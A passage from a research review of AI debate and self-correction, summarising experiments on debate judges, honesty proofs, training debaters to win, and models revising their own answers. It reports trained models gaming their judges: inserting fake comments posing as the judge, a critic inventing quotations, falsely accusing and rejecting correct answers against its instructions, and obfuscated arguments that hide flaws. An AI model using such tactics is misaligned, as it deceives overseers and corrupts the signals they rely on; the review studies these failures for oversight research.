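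Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, although average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate result comes from 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Nineteen corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer. If the debate had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests they ran, so the improvement is probably real.

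The size of the gain is much less certain. With 92 people, the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about ten points either way, so this result alone doesn't show that they ended up better than guessing. The group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, which may have exaggerated the gain.

Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Including them brings the total to 324 people, of whom 58 corrected a mistake and 25 abandoned a right answer. Accuracy across all 324 rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points, with a margin of error of about five, is a better estimate than the headline figure of 16.

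The comparison with consultancy is weaker because only 80 people took part in that condition. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. The case for debate therefore depends on how people changed their answers. With debate, 19 people corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer, compared with 16 and 18 in consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in far more sessions, though from only 68 people.

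Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people a related question that the debate had not covered. The participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. They may have applied what they learned from the debate to the new question, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

### Several people judging one debate

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members never met as a group and did not know that the researchers would combine their answers.

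| Rule for combining three people | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but its lead over an ordinary vote comes from two of the 72 groups. The benefit of voting itself is also modest, since both methods scored close to the 64.8% expected from three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time.

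Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. Among people who read a debate and then discussed it in groups, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, although their average confidence rose by five points. When people instead discussed the question with two language models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### Models that already know the answer

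Model judges had less to learn from these debates. Without any special instructions, they usually knew the facts already:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy also made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, by 7.8 points.

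The contrast in the paper's title, between humans who correct themselves and models that don't, may therefore depend more on prior knowledge than on being human. People started near 50% accuracy and could learn facts from the debate. Most of the models started above 84%, so they had more correct answers that a debate could change than errors it could fix. Khan and colleagues' model judges, which could not have known the answers in advance, improved a great deal with debate.

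To make the judges' position more like a human's, Carro and colleagues instructed half of them to start from a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 sided with its assigned belief more often after debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to abandon it if the debate gave them strong reasons. Some judges may therefore have been playing a role, which makes it hard to tell whether debate changed their minds.

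Panels of these instructed judges did not make the verdict reliable. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which could be chance. Making the copies discuss the case until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

Discussing the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. Outnumbered judges in the Claude panels gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while the opposite was true in the mixed panels. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which change made the difference.

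### Debaters who believe what they argue

Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. For questions with a right answer, researchers usually test this by assigning one debater the true statement and the other the false one. But a debater that believes the false statement may argue for it just as well.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separated belief from truth by using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They counted the answer a model gave most often in five attempts as its belief, and kept only questions that the models answered the same way when reworded. Four models then debated one another, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

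All four debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. A judge that relies on how clear and relevant an argument seems could therefore favour the wrong debater.

Debaters' advantage when arguing for what they believe helps a judge only if their beliefs are accurate. If both debaters in the drug example believed that the trial had shown fewer deaths, the one arguing for "supported" would have the advantage, whether or not the belief was correct. The experiment's questions had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the judge moved closer to the truth.

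When the second debater could read and answer the first one's latest speech, the judge significantly favoured the second debater in most match-ups. Khan and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and the 2026 study by Carro's group all had both sides write at the same time, which removes this advantage.

### Finding out whether a critic will help

Before building a debate, a developer can test whether the critic has an advantage over the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the two on examples from the intended task, using answers already known to be right or wrong. The judge and the critic each rule on every answer independently, and the developer compares their macro-F1 scores. If the critic is no better, its objections are unlikely to improve the verdict. If it is better, the next step is to read some of the judge's rulings to see whether the judge checks the critic's objections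 or just repeats them.

Hearing both sides helps only when the judge needs the help and is capable enough to use it. Kenton and colleagues found small benefits on some tasks when the judge was weaker than the debaters, but not when it was much weaker. Carro and colleagues' results for uninstructed judges broadly fit this pattern. Gemma, the weakest judge in the table, lost the most, and the strongest had little room to improve. Neither study varied only the gap in ability between judge and debaters, so we can't yet say how large that gap should be.

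Giving the critic more information can also create an advantage. For the drug claim, a critic with the full trial report could quote the margin of error even if the summary left it out, and a program could confirm that the quotation appears in the report.

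## Does debate stay truthful when debaters are trained to win?

Training debaters to win can make their answers more accurate, but does not reliably keep the debate truthful. In an August 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, training a critic alongside the model kept the model from learning to fool its judge, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In a similar experiment with a much looser limit, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers. Researchers have proved that honest debaters win in idealised debates, but they assume that the judge is always right about simple claims.

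### Why honesty should win

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, training reinforces whatever behaviour wins debates. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Training should move the debaters towards an equilibrium, where neither could win more often by changing only its own strategy. If an opponent can always expose a lie, lying loses debates, so both debaters do best by telling the truth.

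Suppose Alice claims that the 1,024 hospitals in a drug trial recorded 3,140 deaths. Bob disputes this, and the judge has time to look up only one hospital's record. Alice must split the hospitals in half and give a subtotal for each half. The subtotals must add up to 3,140, so if her total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits that group in half again. After ten splits they are arguing about a single hospital, and its record contradicts Alice. If her total had been right, she could have given true numbers at every split, and the record would have supported her whichever hospital they ended on.

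Bob can do this only if he knows the correct subtotal for every group. The 2018 proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which guarantees that he does.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

Because real debaters have limits, a dishonest one can easily produce a false argument that an equally capable opponent cannot refute in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Beth Barnes with pointing this out in 2020. Barnes called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

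For example, Alice might give a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, yet be unable to tell which step is wrong. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge can't reject every argument in which Bob finds no error, because he would also find none in a long argument that was correct. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes how a debater could create this situation on purpose by making a simple arithmetic claim depend on very hard problems such as discrete logarithms.

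### What the newer protocols prove

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate in 2023, a method that works for debaters with limited computing power and a judge who does less work than either of them. The simplest case is a claim that follows from an explicit procedure. If one debater writes out every step, the other can rerun the procedure and point to the first step that differs. But many questions have no such procedure, and Li and colleagues note that the method covers only a limited class of problems.

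The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to cover more of them. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is furthest off, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, as long as his probabilities are accurate overall. The proof applies only to stable arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. It also guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on how Alice cheats.

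Li and colleagues' protocol, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. In their example, Alice defends a statistical method by claiming that most papers in the field support it, and she puts the share at two thirds. If most papers don't support it, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from her two thirds, and his chance of landing on a misreported paper is at least

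(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Ten such checks would catch Alice about 94% of the time. If she instead claimed that 50 papers out of 99 supported the method, one misreported paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Alice therefore loses if Bob shows that her argument is too fragile.

Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. If the subclaims rest on further subclaims, down to *d* levels, his chance of reaching a false one at the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64. Checking everything would take far longer, because if each claim rests on 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom.

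Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol limited to asking the judge questions and using the answers can achieve this with substantially fewer checks.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly. In the earlier example, the honest debater loses if the judge misreads the hospital's record.

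Much ordinary reasoning is also fragile in Li and colleagues' sense. A 100-step proof fails if any step is wrong, so its ρ is 100. Unless Bob can spot the error himself, he again has a 1% chance of finding it.

It is also unclear whether training real models leads to the equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims a developer would have to defend before relying on debate for safety: that training has come close to the equilibrium, that a model at the equilibrium makes few mistakes, that its error rate stays low once it is in use, and that this rate is low enough to rule out an unacceptable outcome. The formal protocols mainly help with the second claim.

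Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prover barely changed, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. They conclude that incentives that work in theory may not work in training. But this is weak evidence against the protocol, because their models hardly learned anything and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

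A judge's mistakes do more harm if debaters can predict them. Carro and colleagues summarise an argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, and a debater can steer the debate to any of 100 claims by choosing how to break up her argument. If the judge's errors on those claims are independent, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the judge is wrong about at least one. Training then rewards the debater for finding that claim and for using similar ones in later debates. Learning to win approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

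Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk, but they expect that larger panels won't help when most members make the same error. Irving proposes a different defence in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions, so Alice needs an argument that holds up despite a few wrong answers. The analysis again assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

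People also make errors that debaters could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding shifted 369 people's verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

### Training against a judge without a critic

Judge hacking is easy to produce when nobody opposes the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school maths with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries several answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The rewards came from a judge model that did not change during training and saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters over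 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even the most resistant judge, Qwen2.5-7B, approved a slightly larger model's solution whose only error was in the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A critic could have pointed to that step, leaving the judge a single sum to check.

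Wang also asked whether hacking depends on the judge's ability or on the gap between the judge's ability and the model's. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less. How soon a judge was fooled is harder to explain. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which is evidence against the gap as the explanation. But Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model, so the results may not apply when a model is much stronger than its judge.

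### Adding a critic to training

In an early test of debate training, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). But the debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, so the experiment could not show whether training improves the answers a model chooses to give.

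Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style maths problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution as Alice, then criticised it as Bob under a different prompt. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and ruled eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight rulings favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles and left the judge unchanged.

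The baseline had no critic. Another version replaced the judge with a check against the correct answers, to estimate the best result training could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the correct answers. Debate's lead over the baseline is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pool four debate runs that used different prompts and word limits, and there was only one run with correct answers.

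The larger difference came after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's rulings matched the truth less and less often. With a critic, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's rulings stayed about as reliable for much longer. This matters because debate is meant for tasks without known answers, where a developer couldn't see accuracy falling and stop training in time.

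Kenton and colleagues also read what the models wrote and found that, without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice still took mathematical shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks.

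The critic may not be the only reason for this stability. Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Alice therefore changed more slowly, which could also have delayed judge hacking.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for going over. This kept the contest balanced, although Bob became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. They expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit can also keep Bob from explaining a real flaw.

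Training also overrode Bob's instructions. The standard prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against Alice produced the same behaviour. Bob got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so he learned to object to correct ones too. Sometimes he identified steps that Alice had skipped, and sometimes he quibbled over whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

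When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob became less honest, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge, but her replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Her solutions improved even though neither side argued honestly.

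### When the critic exploits the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found a similar split between good answers and bad arguments. They trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on correct answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

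The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, this behaviour took longer to appear, and the critic no longer clearly improved accuracy.

The proposer could keep improving because training compared its attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose a harsh critic cuts the approval rate from 90% to 20% for right answers and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. The judge rejects most right answers, but they still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so the proposer learns to produce right answers. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, the judge increasingly approved wrong answers, and training reinforced them.

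Wells and colleagues describe these results as early signs. The results come from one random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, and their critic exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge until the researchers set a much tighter length limit.

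The difficulty of the problems may also matter. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of its problems before the researchers shortened its reasoning. A critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects an answer, so if most answers are right, the critic has few real errors to find and more reason to invent some. The problems in the DeepMind experiment left more room for genuine criticism. The judges also differed, and both teams found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit.

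Wells and colleagues partly blame the critic's advantage in speaking last. That can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The two experiments differed in all these ways at once, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

### Does the critic need training?

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues used selection as a stand-in for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge scored the results. They then calculated how often the best-scoring solution would be correct if the proposer chose from smaller or larger samples. They could also apply selection to the critic by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's score.

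On programming problems without a critic, the solution the judge scored highest was less likely to be correct when there were more solutions to choose from. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, choosing by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal maths proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal made results worse, and giving the proposer more tokens to think worked better than debate.

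Choosing the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, although the method could have missed small gains. An ordinary prompted critic seemed to provide most of the benefit. In preliminary tests, however, Kenton and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic.

The two findings may be compatible. Selecting from 20 solutions can only bring out tricks the model already uses, while a long training run can teach it new ones, including ways to get past a critic that never changes. Gould and colleagues also used a judge that answered in a single token without reasoning, and turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, so their results may not apply to systems that use reasoning models.

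### Systems that never train on their debates

Most multi-agent software runs debates without training the debaters on the results. Nothing has moved these debaters towards an equilibrium, so developers can learn little from the equilibrium proofs. The main benefit that Kenton and colleagues found, protection against a judge becoming less reliable as training went on, doesn't apply directly either. Tests with untrained debaters are a better guide to how accurate such a system will be.

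Telling a critic to be honest may also work better if it gets no further training. Kenton and colleagues' critic often accepted correct solutions until it was trained not to. A developer can therefore ask a critic to confirm good answers and has no reason to reward it for winning.

But a system can exploit its judge without any training. If it writes 20 answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it is using the same kind of selection that made Gould and colleagues' programming solutions worse. Rewriting prompts to win more approvals could have the same effect. A developer can check for this by testing, on problems with known answers, whether accuracy rises along with the judge's score as the number of candidates grows.

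The models may also have learned persuasive habits from earlier training against other AI judges. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in a judge's approval carried over to new problems more readily than gains in mathematical skill, perhaps because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem. None of these experiments tested whether such habits also work on a different judge. A word limit for critics is a simple precaution, since a judge may favour longer critiques even if no critic has learned to exploit that.

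## Can a model correct its own answer by reflecting on it?

A model can often correct its own answer when the mistake is easy to see on rereading, such as a missing item or a broken rule. On most reasoning questions, asking it to reconsider changes accuracy little or lowers it, because the model also changes some right answers to wrong ones. Many of the gains reported in early papers came from using test results or known correct answers, or from a first prompt that left out part of the task. Training can make a second attempt more useful, but models trained to reason at length already do much of this checking before they answer.

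### What information each loop gets

In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model drafts an answer, then repeatedly comments on it and rewrites it using only its own feedback. Examples in the prompt show the model how to point to a specific phrase and propose a concrete change. Each time it rewrites, the model sees the task and all earlier drafts and comments. When its comments contain a stop signal or the loop reaches its limit, the latest draft becomes the answer.

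ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths answers was that everything looked good 94% of the time, although only about 75% of its first answers were right. At least three quarters of the wrong answers must therefore have received that feedback. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain from reflection on maths rose from almost nothing to more than five points.

Reflexion, from Shinn and colleagues, also gives the model an evaluator's score. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note based on the attempt, the score and any earlier notes. The note goes into a memory that usually holds one to three notes, which the actor reads on its next attempt.

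For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests and software runs them. The model wrote the tests itself, but it could not be sure of the results until the code ran. Shinn and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it, using GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Written reflection without tests | 52% |
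| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so these results are weak evidence about the size of the effects, but they give no sign that reflection helped without tests. Some later accounts overlook the role of the tests. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits Reflexion's 91% on a Python benchmark to "verbal self-reflection alone", but that run also used tests.

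### The critique of 2023

Some early experiments ended the reflection loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the loop with and without this stopping rule, for up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Loop stops at the right answer | Model decides for itself |
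|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The help is especially valuable on the common-sense questions because they have only five options. Guessing at random among the untried options would correct half of a model's errors within two more attempts. That alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, so most of its gain could have come without any useful reflection.

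Huang and colleagues also found that in one of Madaan and colleagues' tests, a writing task with 20 to 30 required concepts, the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to include them all, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, and adding Self-Refine lowered this to 75.1%.

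Reflection also did worse than a vote that used the same number of calls. After one round of reflection, which takes three calls, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on the maths problems. A vote over three independent answers from a slightly earlier version of the model scored 82.5%.

These are old models, and the GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions per benchmark. But *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, reached a similar conclusion. After excluding experiments with known answers or weak first prompts, it found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback.

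The survey found that reflection did work in some cases. It worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training (often on more than 100,000 examples), or when a model could split its answer into parts that were easier to check. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could usually improve an answer if they had good feedback, but had trouble producing that feedback themselves.

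### Repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reconsiders all its answers. It corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers but changes 6 of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, which leaves it with 79 right. Its score falls even though it corrected 25% of its wrong answers and lost only 7.5% of its right ones, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

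Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Here *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the share of wrong answers the model repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers it spoils. With the same *r* and *h* as in the example, a model that starts at 50% gains 8.75 points, while one that starts at 95% loses about 5.9. A model that starts at 95% and repairs a quarter of its wrong answers can spoil no more than 1.3% of its right ones if it is to break even.

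This helps explain why results differ so much. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o again about questions on which a group of agents had disagreed, it changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but well under half of its first answers had been right.

Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks, and reflection lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-benchmark combinations. It did worst on BoolQ, where models answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, much like the question about the drug claim. Accuracy fell there in 20 of 28 cases. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones.

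There were also large gains, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on grade-school maths. But 17.4% is unusually low for that model, so the second pass may have made up for a first prompt that left too little space to work through the problems.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while stronger pressure to change the answer added more new errors than corrections.

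A developer could instead have the model revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained classifiers to make that choice from the first response. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B started at 80.8%, fell to 72.3% when it revised everything, and reached 86.0% with a classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, however, a classifier blocked useful revisions and eliminated an entire 27.6-point gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

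### People and models revising the same answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared five models with crowdworkers. Each participant answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and either kept or changed it. The tasks were to rate the sentiment of 908 film reviews from 1 to 10, match answers to 709 maths questions with the reasoning behind them, and answer 250 questions about the timing of events. The table shows results before and after revision. Film ratings are scored by average squared error, so lower is better.

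| | Film ratings | Maths reasoning | Timing of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

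People improved on all three tasks, but no model did. Tao and colleagues then ran each test ten times to compare reflection with answering afresh. Reflection made all five models' film ratings significantly worse. On the other two tasks, it made no clear difference except for Claude, which lost 2.0 points on maths reasoning and gained 1.8 on timing. They write that reflection never produced a significant gain over answering afresh, but their figures for Claude contradict this.

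People and models also revised one another's answers. People's revisions did at least as much good as harm in nearly every case, even when the model's film ratings had been better than their own. Models usually made one another's ratings worse but improved many of the human ratings, perhaps because those were less accurate to begin with and moved closer to the ratings the model would have given anyway. On maths reasoning, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved most other participants' answers.

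An appendix repeats the maths reasoning test with two newer models. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. The first drop could easily be chance, and GPT-5-mini had little room to improve, but neither result suggests that newer models benefit from this kind of reflection.

The comparison with people is uneven. The required format put the answer before a comment of one or two sentences, so apart from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, the five main models had little room to work anything out before answering. People could think for as long as they liked. Some of the human gain may also come from seeing other people's answers, since participants revised some of these in the second round.

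The prompt may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, because it presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and the model had to agree or disagree with it. When Tao and colleagues told models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings, and reflection was still harmful but less so.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

To correct an answer, a model has to detect that it is wrong, find the mistake and produce a better answer. If it succeeded at each step 60% of the time, it would correct only 21.6% of its errors.

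Earlier research found that models had most trouble finding the mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) showed that models struggled to find even clear-cut mistakes in a chain of reasoning. The models did better across five reasoning tasks when told where the mistake was. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), even leading models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution.

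Tao and colleagues found that the weak point of self-correction depends on the task and the model. On maths reasoning, models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish between the two to some extent. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

They then tested repair by telling each model whether its answer to a maths reasoning question was right. Each question had four options, so a model that knew its answer was wrong and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% of its errors, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral and Llama repaired only about 17%, worse than guessing. Telling models they were right had a more consistent benefit, as they kept at least 97% of those answers.

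However, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that Li found weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, perhaps because the mistakes that stronger models still make are harder to fix. Both findings may be right, since Li measured correction without outside help, while Tao and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong.

### Does revision need new information?

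Tao and colleagues argue that revision without outside information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer. The model produced its first answer from the question alone, so that answer adds no new evidence. Their argument would hold for an ideal reasoner, which immediately draws every possible conclusion from a question.

Real models have limited time to compute. Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. The question contains all the information needed, but finding the answer takes work. If the model tries 83 and 97, it can multiply them and confirm the answer without outside information. Models trained to reason at length benefit in the same way, by trying an approach, checking it and changing course before they answer.

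People can improve their own answers by revising them, which also counts against the argument that revision without new information can never help. Tao and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that these models made poor use of a second pass under these prompts, but not that a second pass must fail.

The argument is stronger when the prompt leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, because rereading can't supply it.

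### When checking is easier than solving

The best recent evidence for plain reflection comes from problems with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on satisfiability problems. In these, the model gets a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and has to find a set of true and false values that meets them all. To check an answer, it only has to go through the list.

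A second pass helped every model on these problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%. But on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku corrected wrong answers to 12.75% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily answers could be checked for each type of question in that benchmark. Reflection tended to help more on the types rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65.

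Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a vote or a longer first attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone. Reflection worked best in a case where a short program could check the answer almost instantly and without error.

### Training a model to correct itself

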